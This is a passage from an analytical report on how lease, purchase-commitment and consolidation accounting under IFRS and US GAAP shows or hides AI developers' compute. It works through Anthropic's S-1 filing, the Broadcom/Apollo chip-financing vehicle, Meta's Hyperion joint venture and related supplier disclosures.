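| The supplier can freely swap the hardware and gains by doing so | None | None |

The amount recorded also depends on the interest rate used to discount the payments. A developer should use the rate implicit in the lease, but KPMG notes that customers can rarely work this out, so they often use the rate at which they could borrow to obtain a similar asset. For the same fixed payments, a developer that can borrow at 5 per cent records about $4,330 million and a riskier one that pays 12 per cent records about $3,605 million, though neither figure measures how much computing the cluster can do.

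### Would American rules show less?

The large American developers follow ASC 842, the FASB's leasing standard, rather than IFRS 16. The FASB and the IASB developed the two standards together, and their definitions of a lease are very close. As EisnerAmper explains, a company that gets hardware from a vendor under US GAAP also has to determine whether it controls the use of an identified asset. If it does and hasn't bought the hardware, it has a lease. If it doesn't control the use of an identified asset, it has a service contract.

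Under ASC 842, a company also records a lease only once the asset is available, can leave out most leases of 12 months or less, and excludes payments that depend on usage. All the amounts in the table would be the same under US GAAP.

The accounting under IFRS and US GAAP can differ after the lease begins. Under IFRS, the developer depreciates the $4,100 million asset by a fifth each year and records interest on the liability separately. In the first year, it records $820 million in depreciation and $287 million in interest, and the asset falls to $3,280 million. Under US GAAP, if the lease is an operating lease, the developer records the same $1,000 million expense each year, and the asset falls to only about $3,387 million after the first year. If it is a finance lease, which typically covers most of an asset's useful life or value, the figures match those under IFRS. Chips go out of date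 quickly, so a five-year lease of chips could well be a finance lease.

IFRS also requires the developer to update its liability when rent linked to an inflation index goes up. US GAAP generally doesn't, so the IFRS figure could be somewhat higher over a long lease.

The leasing rules therefore offer little support for the claim that IFRS would reveal more compute. In the operating lease above, the asset is slightly smaller under IFRS after the first year. A developer that switched to IFRS would still leave undelivered clusters, usage-based payments and most cloud reservations off its balance sheet.

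The terms of a contract, and how a company judges them, can matter much more than the choice of standard. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026) compares two American payment companies. PayPal includes data centres among its leases, while Block records the cost of similar facilities as a product development expense. Their contracts may differ, so neither is necessarily wrong. Companies also obtain AI computing through both leases and service contracts. Company filings collected by Hudson Labs show that Oracle had $10 billion of purchase and similar obligations in November 2025, mainly for cloud capacity, while Broadcom describes leases that give a customer access to compute.

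The credit-rating agency Moody's has a wider concern about the American figures, judging by the title of its *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. IFRS measures lease payments in much the same way, so switching to it would probably not remove most of the risk of understatement.

### The IASB's review of IFRS 16

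Between June and October 2025, the IASB asked for comments on how well IFRS 16 works. The IASB staff paper *Other matters relevant to the assessment of the effects of IFRS 16* (2026) reports that some respondents said it could be hard to tell whether a contract contained a lease. They had trouble deciding who directs the use of an asset when several parties helped to design it, and whether a supplier gains from substituting the asset. Two European organisations also worried that "Asset as a Service" arrangements, in which customers use assets by subscribing to a cloud platform, might count as leases.

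The staff accepted that some of these judgements were difficult, especially for new kinds of contract, but recommended no change. Only a few people had raised each point, no investors or other users of accounts had commented, and the staff saw no evidence that companies were widely reaching different answers. They also thought that more examples could soon go out of date as contracts evolved. Developers therefore have to assess AI computing contracts by analogy with those for ships, batteries and fibre-optic cables.

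On 21 July 2026, all 12 members of the IASB agreed that IFRS 16 is working as intended overall (*Post-implementation Review of IFRS 16 Leases*, IASB, 2026). They also agreed to take no action on the difficulties with identifying leases, but the board will look for ways to make lease liabilities cheaper to calculate and update. It expected to publish its full response to the comments in the last quarter of the year (IASB, 2026). The FASB finished its own review in November 2025. *FASB Issues Post-Implementation Review Report for Its Leases Standard* (Garwood, 2025) reports that ASC 842 gives investors better information but took companies more work to adopt than expected.

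A few people told the IASB that companies could keep leases off the balance sheet by structuring them as services, shortening them or making the payments variable. The IASB staff paper *Overall assessment of IFRS 16 and finalising decisions in this PIR* (2026) reports that two credit-rating agencies disagreed about how common this was. One saw signs that variable payments might have become more common, while the other saw much less structuring than under the previous standard.

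The staff doubted that the problem was widespread. They argued that suppliers charge more when a lease is short or its payments are variable, because they take on more risk, so such terms are an expensive way to improve a balance sheet. This is plausible for AI chips, which lose value quickly and which suppliers often buy with borrowed money. The argument is weaker for substitution rights. A cloud provider with many similar clusters may want the freedom to move customers between them, and might even offer a discount for it. If the provider really can move them and gains by doing so, the contract is a service, and a developer that prefers to keep $4,100 million of debt off its balance sheet has little reason to object to the substitution right.

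## How much of a frontier developer's compute do its accounts show now?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents most of its computing capacity, so its accounts are a good test of how much rented compute outsiders can see. It filed its registration statement, or S-1, on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November. The S-1 contains the company's accounts, prepared under US GAAP, and a long description of its business and risks. The accounts for 2023 to 2025 are audited, but the figures for the first half of 2026 are not.

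### Little equipment, enormous contracts

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). On 30 June it had about $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started, roughly 670 times that spending, and about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments.

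The carrying amount of Anthropic's equipment also reflects earlier purchases and depreciation. Commentators have focused on the commitments rather than this amount, but the company's cash gives a rough upper limit. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. It has therefore spent about $10 billion more than customers have paid it, on equipment and running the business combined. Running the business probably took part of that, since compute alone cost 160 per cent of revenue in 2025. The equipment Anthropic has paid for so far therefore probably cost less than $10 billion.

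This limit doesn't apply to right-of-use assets, because a company can lease a data centre without paying much up front. But these assets were probably still small compared with the commitments. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had only $50.2 billion of signed leases that had not yet started, and its first dedicated data centre began operating in 2026. So although Anthropic depends on compute, its balance sheet probably consists mostly of cash. Only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves at the end of June, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

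Anthropic records the compute it has already used as an expense. Its half-year compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter alone the expense was $9.863 billion, 77 per cent more than in the second, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026).

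The expense is a better guide to current use than anything on the balance sheet, but prices distort it. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) connects the change to compute bought at short notice, which Anthropic told investors costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Its compute use therefore probably grew by less than 77 per cent.

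### Why the published totals differ

Journalists who read the first filing reported very different totals. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put future compute and infrastructure leases at $417 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a range of $542 billion to $567 billion by adding to the same $417 billion an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity on TPUs, Google's AI chips, for 2028 to 2031. Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but this can't be right if, as Global Data Center Hub reports, unstarted leases were only $50.2 billion and purchase commitments only $54.6 billion on that day.

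Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Kahn doesn't break down the extra $275 billion, but it matches the sum of the top TPU estimate and the $125.2 billion of rent that Forlini reports for five-year chip leases. Mowshowitz and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, both arrived at about $800 billion.

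Anthropic left its own total blank in the first filing. It filled in $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised this to $900.9 billion on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes the later figure as purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing.

Global Data Center Hub warns that the measures in the first filing overlap, so readers cannot simply add them. Suppose, for example, that a developer signs a $30 billion agreement with a cloud provider in May, with $20 billion for the lease of a dedicated cluster and $10 billion for ordinary cloud services. In August the two companies raise the total to $45 billion. The developer's June figures include $20 billion under leases and $10 billion under purchase commitments. It reports the extra $15 billion as an event after June, and also gives $45 billion as its total commitment to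 that provider. A reader who adds all four figures gets $90 billion, twice the real amount.

Anthropic's June leases, its June purchase commitments and the roughly $245 billion it added after June total $832 billion. That is close to the estimates of $800 billion, but the match doesn't rule out double counting, because the estimates may come from adding up the same figures.

The totals also mix firm promises with conditional ones. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity: $44.9 billion to Microsoft, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $121.3 billion to Google. They become payable only as the providers deliver. By contrast, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions such as the supplier finding finance, or comes from contracts that can be terminated. For example, $34.9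 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on its facility.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX show that a headline figure can be much larger than the firm obligation. Forlini reports that the contracts give access to up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. But according to Cape Fear Advisors, either company can end them on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. At full delivery Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, so if it gave notice then, it would owe roughly another $9 billion.

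Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, which leaves about half for later years. The $70.7 billion is probably the most useful of these figures for an outsider who wants to know how much compute Anthropic will have soon. It is about 1.8 times the annualized third-quarter compute expense, although payments and expenses don't fall in exactly the same periods.

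### Where each item appears

The table sorts Anthropic's compute by how visible it is in its accounts. The first two rows assume that Anthropic groups its assets as most American companies do.

| Item | Reported amount | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment that Anthropic owns | $482 million bought in the first half of 2026 | Recognised inside a larger total, property and equipment |
| Leases that have started | Only chips and sites already available | Recognised inside a larger total, right-of-use assets |
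| Leases signed but not started | $321.4 billion at 30 June | Disclosed only in the notes |
| Fixed or minimum purchase commitments | $265.6 billion at 30 June | Disclosed only in the notes |
| Agreements signed or amended after June | About $245 billion | Disclosed only in the notes |
| TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion, estimated | Described in the prospectus, but not in its table of commitments |
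| Compute already used | $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 | Recognised as an expense, which leaves no asset |
| Number of chips, and their division between training and serving customers | None | Absent |

Auditors have checked only a small part of these amounts. In the latest audited figures, for December 2025, Anthropic's leases that had not yet started were about a sixth of the amount it reported in June, and its purchase commitments were about a fifth.

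More of Anthropic's compute should appear on its balance sheet over time. Under an approach it calls Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips itself and has partners run them in dedicated facilities. It signs for the buildings before choosing the chips, and it expects equipment leases and purchases to make up a growing part of its spending. The $125.2 billion of chip rent excludes interest, so it may be close to the amount Anthropic will record for those leases once the chips arrive.

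### Chips, sites, power and suppliers

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. It typically arranges compute 12 to 18 months before the capacity becomes available. Its equipment leases with Broadcom, a chip company that also helps finance the hardware, last five years. These details don't show how many chips Anthropic can use. SpaceX's prospectus gives a price for the capacity it provides to Anthropic, but not the number of processors or whether Anthropic has exclusive use of them, which would help determine whether the contract contains a lease.

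The filing names Fluidstack as a provider of data centre development and operations. It gives more detail on power, because some of Anthropic's longest obligations are for electricity. Some power and data centre contracts run for 20 years, at prices that rise each year. Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired generators, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel, with no cap on the cost. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data centre company's power purchases.

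These contracts will outlast several generations of chips. A large share of the payments due after 2030 may therefore be for buildings and electricity rather than chips.

Announcements give capacity in physical units, which the dollar commitments do not. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists Anthropic's agreements for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and five gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. But "up to" indicates a maximum, and the announcements don't show how much capacity has been built.

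Suppliers' accounts fill some of the gaps. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its business partners' filings from that year and counted 18 supplier, investor or host relationships. Both sides named the other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Akamai, a cloud company, names Anthropic in its filings, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai, even though Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to it over seven years. The contract's average yearly value equals about 39 per cent of Akamai's annual revenue. Google's contract is much larger, but its yearly value is only about 4 per cent of the revenue of its parent Alphabet, which refers to Anthropic as "a private company".

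The sections on major shareholders and related persons don't help much either, because they are based on voting shares and the suppliers that invested in Anthropic hold non-voting shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of the non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners".

### Training or serving customers?

Outsiders would especially like to know how much compute goes into building new models. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. These can't both be compute costs, because they add up to $12.1 billion, more than Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense of $8.9 billion. The larger figure matches Anthropic's total research and development expense, which would normally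 include salaries.

If serving customers cost $2.4 billion in total, at least $6.5 billion of the compute expense, or nearly three-quarters, went on something else. Most of that probably went on training runs and experiments. But some may have gone on free users, employees' own use of Claude, or idle capacity, so $6.5 billion is not an estimate of training compute.

### How other developers compare

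A developer that owns its data centres shows far more of its compute on its balance sheet. Alphabet owns most of the data centres that train and run its Gemini models, and records them under property and equipment. Its annual reports also separate technical infrastructure from office space, so readers can estimate the value of its servers more closely. For a sense of scale, Microsoft had $475.6 billion of long-lived assets in June 2026, although this includes offices and goodwill.

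Figures from companies that own their machines have the opposite problem to Anthropic's, because they include machines used by other companies. Anthropic's contract with Google is worth about $16.5 billion a year. The machines Google uses to fulfil it will mostly appear among Alphabet's assets, although they run a competitor's models.

SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. Its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), reports that it was training its Grok 5 model at its COLOSSUS II data centre while selling capacity there and at COLOSSUS to Anthropic, initially for $1.25 billion a month. Measuring xAI's compute by SpaceX's equipment would therefore include chips that Anthropic was using.

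SpaceX's quarterly report may indicate how much compute Anthropic uses. An unnamed "Customer B" accounted for $5.028 billion of revenue in the third quarter, 34.5 per cent of the total, and Bloomberg reported that this customer is Anthropic. Anthropic put its short-term compute for the same quarter at $5.0 billion without naming the supplier. The two figures are nearly equal, but neither company has confirmed the match in its filings.

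OpenAI discloses the least because it has not published any accounts. Parekh expects it to list on the stock market next year. Until then, outsiders have to rely on its leaked results for 2025 and whatever its suppliers disclose. For example, Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but that figure doesn't show how much equipment OpenAI owns or leases.

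### What would change under IFRS?

If Anthropic switched to IFRS, the equipment it owns and the leases that have started would stay on its balance sheet at much the same amounts, though the recorded value of what US GAAP calls operating leases would fall slightly faster. Part of the rent on those leases would become interest, which companies report below operating profit, so Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss would be smaller even though it used the same amount of compute.

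Under IFRS, the notes could show more about these leases. Paragraph 53 of IFRS 16 requires a company to disclose the carrying amount of its right-of-use assets by class of underlying asset. If Anthropic treated chips and buildings as separate classes, readers would see how much of the total was chips. US GAAP doesn't require this split, though it does require the average remaining lease term and discount rate, which IFRS does not.

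The $321.4 billion of unstarted leases would stay off the balance sheet because the suppliers haven't delivered anything. Both sets of rules provide for disclosing such leases in the notes, but IFRS 16 leaves the company more room to decide what readers need, so the amount might be less prominent.

The SpaceX contracts would probably not appear on the balance sheet either, even if they contain leases. Under both sets of rules, a lease is enforceable only until either side could leave without a significant penalty. The first agreement began in May 2026 and can end no earlier than early April 2027, about 11 months later. If neither company would face a significant penalty for leaving then, Anthropic could treat the agreement as a short-term lease and expense the payments.

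Accounts prepared under IFRS might show less about purchase commitments than those prepared under US GAAP. IAS 16 and IAS 38 require companies to disclose commitments to buy equipment and intangible assets, but no IFRS standard has a general rule for commitments to buy services, such as cloud computing. US GAAP requires companies to disclose some long-term purchase obligations, including non-cancellable ones that helped the supplier finance the facilities. That description seems to fit several of Anthropic's contracts. The US markets regulator also requires companies to discuss their material cash needs under known contracts, so a company listed in New York would have to explain large commitments whichever accounting standards it used. An unlisted developer that reported under IFRS could leave much of the $265.6 billion out of its accounts, unless it judged that readers needed the figure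 to understand its finances.

A developer may have to disclose its commitments to a supplier that is also an investor. IAS 24, the standard on related parties, requires this if the investor has significant influence over the developer. Such influence usually comes from voting rights, which Amazon and Google don't have, but large transactions between the companies can also be evidence of it. US GAAP has a similar test, so switching to IFRS would probably not bring more of these contracts into the notes.

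The $500 million power guarantee would normally appear at a small estimated value under either set of rules, because Anthropic pays only if the data centre company doesn't. The TPU estimate for 2028 to 2031 would stay off the balance sheet. Anthropic might have to capitalise some of its training costs, which could add billions of dollars to its intangible assets, but that amount would represent compute it had already used.

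## What happens when another company or a financing vehicle owns the chips?

The chips that Anthropic leases belong to other companies. At least one of these is a financing vehicle, a separate legal entity that exists only to own chips, borrow against them and lease them out. A developer applies the lease test to determine whether it controls the use of such chips, and a different test to determine whether it controls the vehicle. If it controls the vehicle, it must consolidate it, adding the vehicle's assets and debts to its own as though the two were one company.

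Suppose a vehicle borrows $9.5 billion, raises $500 million from shareholders and buys $10 billion of chips, which it leases to a developer for five years at $2 billion a year. If the developer controls the vehicle, it records the $10 billion of chips and the $9.5 billion of debt, and leaves out the lease because both parties belong to the same group. If it doesn't control the vehicle, it still controls the use of the chips for five years, so it instead records a right-of-use asset and a lease liability of about $8.2 billion each, at 7 per cent interest. Keeping the vehicle out of its accounts therefore reduces the recorded asset by less than a fifth.

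### How accountants decide who controls a vehicle

Under paragraph 7 of IFRS 10, the consolidation standard, a company controls another entity if it has power over the entity, has exposure or rights to variable returns from it, and can use its power to affect those returns. Power means the current ability to direct the activities that most affect the entity's results. Variable returns include losses as well as profits. The third condition separates owners from agents. Somebody who runs a vehicle for a market fee may have power over it, but uses that power for the investors.

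In an ordinary company, whoever has most of the votes usually has power. In a financing vehicle there is little to vote on, because contracts fix in advance what it buys, whom it leases to and how it repays its lenders. Accountants therefore look for the decisions that remain. In one of IFRS 10's examples, an entity buys unpaid customer bills and collects them under fixed instructions. If a customer defaults, an investor has to take over the bill and manage it. Managing defaults is the only activity that can significantly change the entity's returns, so that investor has power even before any customer defaults.

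A lessee makes many decisions about the chips, but most of them don't give it control of the vehicle that owns them. In 2015 the IFRS Interpretations Committee considered vehicles that own one asset and lease it to one customer. It concluded that such a vehicle's returns depend on whether the customer pays and what the asset is worth when the lease ends. The right to use the asset during the lease would not normally give the customer power over either. A customer could still have power through other rights, such as those under a loan it had made to the vehicle.

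The first test under US GAAP is whether the entity is a variable interest entity, broadly one whose shareholders have put in too little money to absorb its likely losses or have no real power over it. Equity below 10 per cent of assets is presumed to be too little unless there is evidence to the contrary. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, explains that the entity's "primary beneficiary" must consolidate it. The primary beneficiary is the party that both makes the decisions that most affect the entity's results and shares in its losses or benefits.

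IFRS and US GAAP usually lead to the same consolidation decision for a thinly funded vehicle, but they are more likely to differ for a company with ordinary shareholders. If a developer held 45 per cent of the votes in a chip-owning company and thousands of small investors held the rest, the developer might have to consolidate the company under IFRS. US GAAP generally requires a majority of the votes for consolidation.

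### The vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic

In June 2026 Broadcom reorganised part of its plan to supply Anthropic with TPUs, the chips it develops with Google. According to its quarterly report for the period to 3 May, Broadcom arranged for "an investor partner" to take on agreements to buy racks of chips, along with the related leases to "a customer". Broadcom also agreed to support the customer's lease obligations over five years, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion. The note describing the arrangement doesn't name either company. Cape Fear Advisors used another part of the report to identify the partner as the investment firm Apollo, and used Broadcom's April filing and the financing announcement to identify the customer as Anthropic.

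Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies AI XPV Platform as the vehicle that owns the racks. Investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed to lend it $34.5 billion, enough for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. The debt consists of $6 billion of A1 notes, $24 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes, which the vehicle repays last. Broadcom's support covers only the A1 and A2 notes. Press reports cited by Cape Fear Advisors put the vehicle's equity, which ranks below all the notes, at about $800 million. That is little more than 2 per cent of the vehicle's funding, so the vehicle is almost certainly a variable interest entity.

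Anthropic has the weakest case for consolidating the vehicle. It decides what the chips do, but it owes rent regardless of what the vehicle earns, and nothing in Broadcom's note gives it a say in what happens after a default.

Broadcom looks more like the investor in IFRS 10's example. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it could lose a lot of money if it handles this badly. But its quarterly report describes a guarantee to an outside party. If Broadcom expected to consolidate the vehicle, it would more naturally have reported the vehicle's debt as its own. The remaining candidate is Apollo, which sponsors the vehicle, holds its first-loss equity and buys its senior notes. Apollo's funds may not have to consolidate the vehicle either, because under both sets of rules investment funds measure most of their holdings at fair value. The racks might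 then not appear as equipment on any listed company's balance sheet.

This allocation is an inference from the contracts. Cape Fear Advisors also places the debt with the vehicle rather than with Anthropic, but it wrote in July, before Anthropic's accounts were public. It flagged Anthropic's treatment of the vehicle as something to check in those accounts.

Press reports in the spring went further. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, repeats a description of the whole deal as an "off-balance-sheet chip lease". That could be true only of the vehicle's debt. Under both IFRS and US GAAP, a five-year lease with fixed rent goes on the lessee's balance sheet once the chips are available for the lessee to use, regardless of who owns them.

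Anthropic will probably record the lease in stages. Epoch AI reported in August that the first racks were being deployed and that lenders would release their money in about 16 instalments, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. Davis Polk, the law firm that advised Anthropic on its April agreement with Google and Broadcom, said in *Anthropic multi-gigawatt compute transaction* that the agreement's capacity should start to come online in 2027. Anthropic's right-of-use asset for these chips will therefore probably be small at the end of 2026 and grow during 2027.

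The debt gives a rough idea of how large the asset could become. If the rent repaid all $34.5 billion in five equal annual payments, at an average interest rate of about 6 per cent, Anthropic would pay about $8.2 billion a year. Those payments would be worth about $32 billion when discounted at 8.5 per cent, the interest rate on the B notes. The asset would be smaller if the lenders expect to recover part of their money by selling the used racks.

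Anthropic also has an equipment lease with Broadcom itself. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash for the quarterly rent. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during a breach, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. At 9 per cent, notes issued for $1 billion of rent would grow to about $1.43 billion after four years.

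The notes could cover about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion commitment to lease TPU capacity, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Paying in notes replaces one liability with another and doesn't change the right-of-use asset. That asset also wouldn't change if Broadcom passed more of its leases to a financing vehicle, as long as the lease terms stayed the same.

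### What a guarantor records

The $29 billion in Broadcom's report is the most it could have to pay. US GAAP requires guarantors to disclose this maximum before deducting anything they might recover. IFRS 7, the standard on financial instrument disclosures, also requires companies to disclose the maximum amount of a guarantee. Broadcom's exposure grows as the racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent.

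The liability that Broadcom records for the guarantee should be far smaller, because both sets of rules initially base it on the guarantee's fair value. The A2 notes pay 5.75 per cent and the B notes 8.5 per cent. Epoch AI treats the difference of 2.75 percentage points as an upper limit on what Broadcom's support is worth to the A2 investors, because the vehicle also repays them first, which lowers their rate too. On $24 billion of notes, that is $660 million a year at the start, and less as the vehicle repays them.

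Google plays a similar role for some of the buildings. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. Fluidstack rents the data centres from them, and Anthropic rents from Fluidstack. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York, Google can pay any rent that Fluidstack misses and take over the lease, or fund a termination payment towards the project's debt.

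A right to take over a lease after a default doesn't give Google or Broadcom the present ability to direct the use of the building or the chips, so neither records them as an asset. However, if Anthropic or Fluidstack stopped paying, control of a large amount of computing capacity could quickly pass to a guarantor, a risk that a reader would find in the notes to the guarantor's financial statements.

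### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Meta used a joint venture to finance Hyperion, a two-gigawatt data centre in Louisiana. Under the terms it announced in October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 per cent of the venture and Meta owns 20 per cent. The venture owns the buildings and their power and cooling equipment, which Meta will rent. *GPU infrastructure*, a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, reports that the deal raised over $27 billion of debt. The borrower was a separate vehicle set up by Blue Owl, rather than Meta or the venture.

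Gianluca Bacchiocchi, a partner at the firm, says in the briefing that the structure allowed Meta to deconsolidate the data centre. Meta has guaranteed part of the site's future value, so it is exposed to the venture's results. Whether it must consolidate the venture therefore depends on whether Meta has power over it. Blue Owl's majority stake is evidence that Meta doesn't, but Meta manages the construction and the property. If these tasks involve the decisions that matter most to the venture's results, the case for leaving the venture off Meta's balance sheet is much weaker. IFRS 10 would require the same judgement. If Meta did have to consolidate the venture, it would record the data centre, but Blue Owl's vehicle would still owe the $27 billion.

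Meta's lease runs for four years, with options to renew for four years at a time. Under both sets of rules, Meta counts only the first four years unless it is reasonably certain to renew. With a hypothetical rent of $2 billion a year and interest rate of 6 per cent, the right-of-use asset would be about $6.9 billion for a four-year lease and about $22.9 billion for a 20-year lease.

Lenders would be reluctant to finance a specialised building backed only by a four-year lease, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves and the data centre is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap. For example, if the guaranteed value were $20 billion and the actual value were $14 billion, Meta would pay $6 billion.

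The guarantee makes leaving more expensive for Meta, which makes renewal more likely. Under paragraph B38 of IFRS 16, if a guarantee gives the owner substantially the same return whether or not the customer renews, the customer must assume that it will renew. If Meta reported under IFRS, it would therefore have to show that the cap and conditions on its guarantee leave the venture with a real risk of loss, or else record an amount closer to the $22.9 billion.

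IFRS and US GAAP also treat the guarantee itself slightly differently. Under IFRS, a lessee adds to its liability whatever it expects to pay under the guarantee, while under US GAAP it adds only an amount it will probably owe. Neither approach puts the maximum possible payment on the balance sheet, which is one way reported lease commitments could understate the economic risk, as Moody's has warned.

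According to Clifford Chance, the contract's terms also allowed Meta to classify it as an operating lease, a category that IFRS doesn't have for lessees. But Meta would record a right-of-use asset under either US GAAP or IFRS, so the four-year term affects the size of its balance sheet far more than the classification does.

### What other companies' accounts add

A financing vehicle's lenders and guarantors may have to disclose more about it than the developer that uses its chips. IFRS 12 covers structured entities, in which voting rights don't determine who has control. If a company has an interest in a structured entity but doesn't consolidate it, the standard requires the company to describe the entity's purpose, size and financing, and to state its own maximum exposure to loss. The company must also explain any significant judgement about who controls the entity.

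If Broadcom reported under IFRS, its guarantee would bring it within these rules. Anthropic might fall outside them, because a lessee that pays fixed rent doesn't share in the vehicle's gains and losses. US GAAP requires similar disclosures and makes a similar distinction. Anthropic's accounts could therefore show the size of the lease without showing that a vehicle with 2 per cent equity owns the chips.

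Suppliers also report revenue that customers have promised but the suppliers haven't yet earned. Paragraph 120 of IFRS 15 requires a total for these promises and an indication of when the supplier will earn the money, and US GAAP requires the same. Google's cloud business reported $462.3 billion. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Google's finance chief attributed the figure's near-doubling partly to sales of TPU hardware. The total combines all of Google's cloud customers without naming them, so readers can't use it to confirm what Anthropic has ordered. It also excludes rent from leases, which owners report in a separate schedule of future payments, and suppliers may exclude contracts that last a year or less.

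Disclosures about major customers come closer to identifying who uses the chips. Under paragraph 34 of IFRS 8, a listed company must report its revenue from any customer that accounts for 10 per cent or more of the total, though it needn't name the customer. The American rule is almost identical, and is why SpaceX's quarterly report refers to a "Customer B".

The rule works poorly when chips pass through an intermediary. Broadcom reports that a single distributor accounted for 42 per cent of its revenue in the quarter to May 2026, which doesn't show who ends up with the products. The company also estimates that its five largest end customers, through all channels, accounted for about 45 per cent, but it doesn't give a figure for each. Analysts have had to estimate the revenue from individual customers. James, writing for Tom's Hardware, reports that the bank Mizuho estimated Broadcom's AI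 revenue from Anthropic at $21 billion in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027.

Small suppliers can disclose much more. TeraWulf, a data centre developer, said in a July filing that it would lease about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky to Anthropic for 20 years, with delivery between late 2027 and early 2028. CoreWeave, a much larger cloud company, announced a contract with Anthropic in April that press reports valued at $6.8 billion, but when Cape Fear Advisors searched CoreWeave's 2026 filings in July, it found no mention of Anthropic.

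### The same chips on two balance sheets, or on none

A leased chip can show up on both the owner's and the developer's balance sheets, depending partly on how the owner classifies the lease. If the owner keeps most of the chip's risks and rewards, the lease is an operating lease. The owner continues to list the chip as equipment, and the developer records a right-of-use asset. If the lease passes nearly all of the risks and rewards to the developer, it is a finance lease, and the owner removes the chip from its equipment and records the rent it is owed. US GAAP uses different names for some of these leases but classifies them in much the same way.

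| Arrangement | Owner's balance sheet | Developer's balance sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year lease of new chips | Equipment | Right-of-use asset |
| Lease for most of the chips' useful life | Money owed by the developer | Right-of-use asset |
| Developer consolidates the vehicle that owns the chips | Equipment, in the vehicle's own accounts | Equipment |
| Cloud service on the provider's chips | Equipment | Nothing |
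| Lease with rent that depends entirely on usage | Usually equipment | Nothing |
| Chips not yet delivered | Nothing, apart from any deposit | Nothing, apart from any deposit |

AI XPV Platform probably has a finance lease, since five years of rent should cover most of the racks' cost. If so, adding its equipment to Anthropic's right-of-use assets would count the racks only once. When Anthropic uses Google's own data centres through a cloud service, the chips are also counted once, but they appear only on Google's balance sheet.

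A building is more likely to appear on several balance sheets if it is leased and then subleased. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's project companies own the data centre and lease it to Fluidstack for an initial ten years. Suppose Fluidstack sublets all of it to Anthropic for the same ten years. Under US GAAP, Fluidstack classifies the sublease by comparing its length with the life of the building. Ten years is a small part of that life, so Fluidstack would probably keep its right-of-use asset, and the building would appear on the balance sheets of TeraWulf, Fluidstack and Anthropic. Under IFRS, Fluidstack compares the sublease with its own ten-year lease. Because the two are the same length, Fluidstack would replace its right-of-use asset with a claim on Anthropic's rent, and the building would appear only on the balance sheets of TeraWulf and Anthropic.

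Before delivery, the same rack of TPUs can be counted in the notes to three companies' financial statements, even though no balance sheet includes it. It can count towards Google's $462.3 billion of promised revenue, Broadcom's maximum exposure and Anthropic's leases that haven't started. Adding Google's figure to Anthropic's total commitments would therefore count some contracts twice, once from the seller's side and once from the buyer's.

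## Could balance-sheet figures measure how concentrated compute is?

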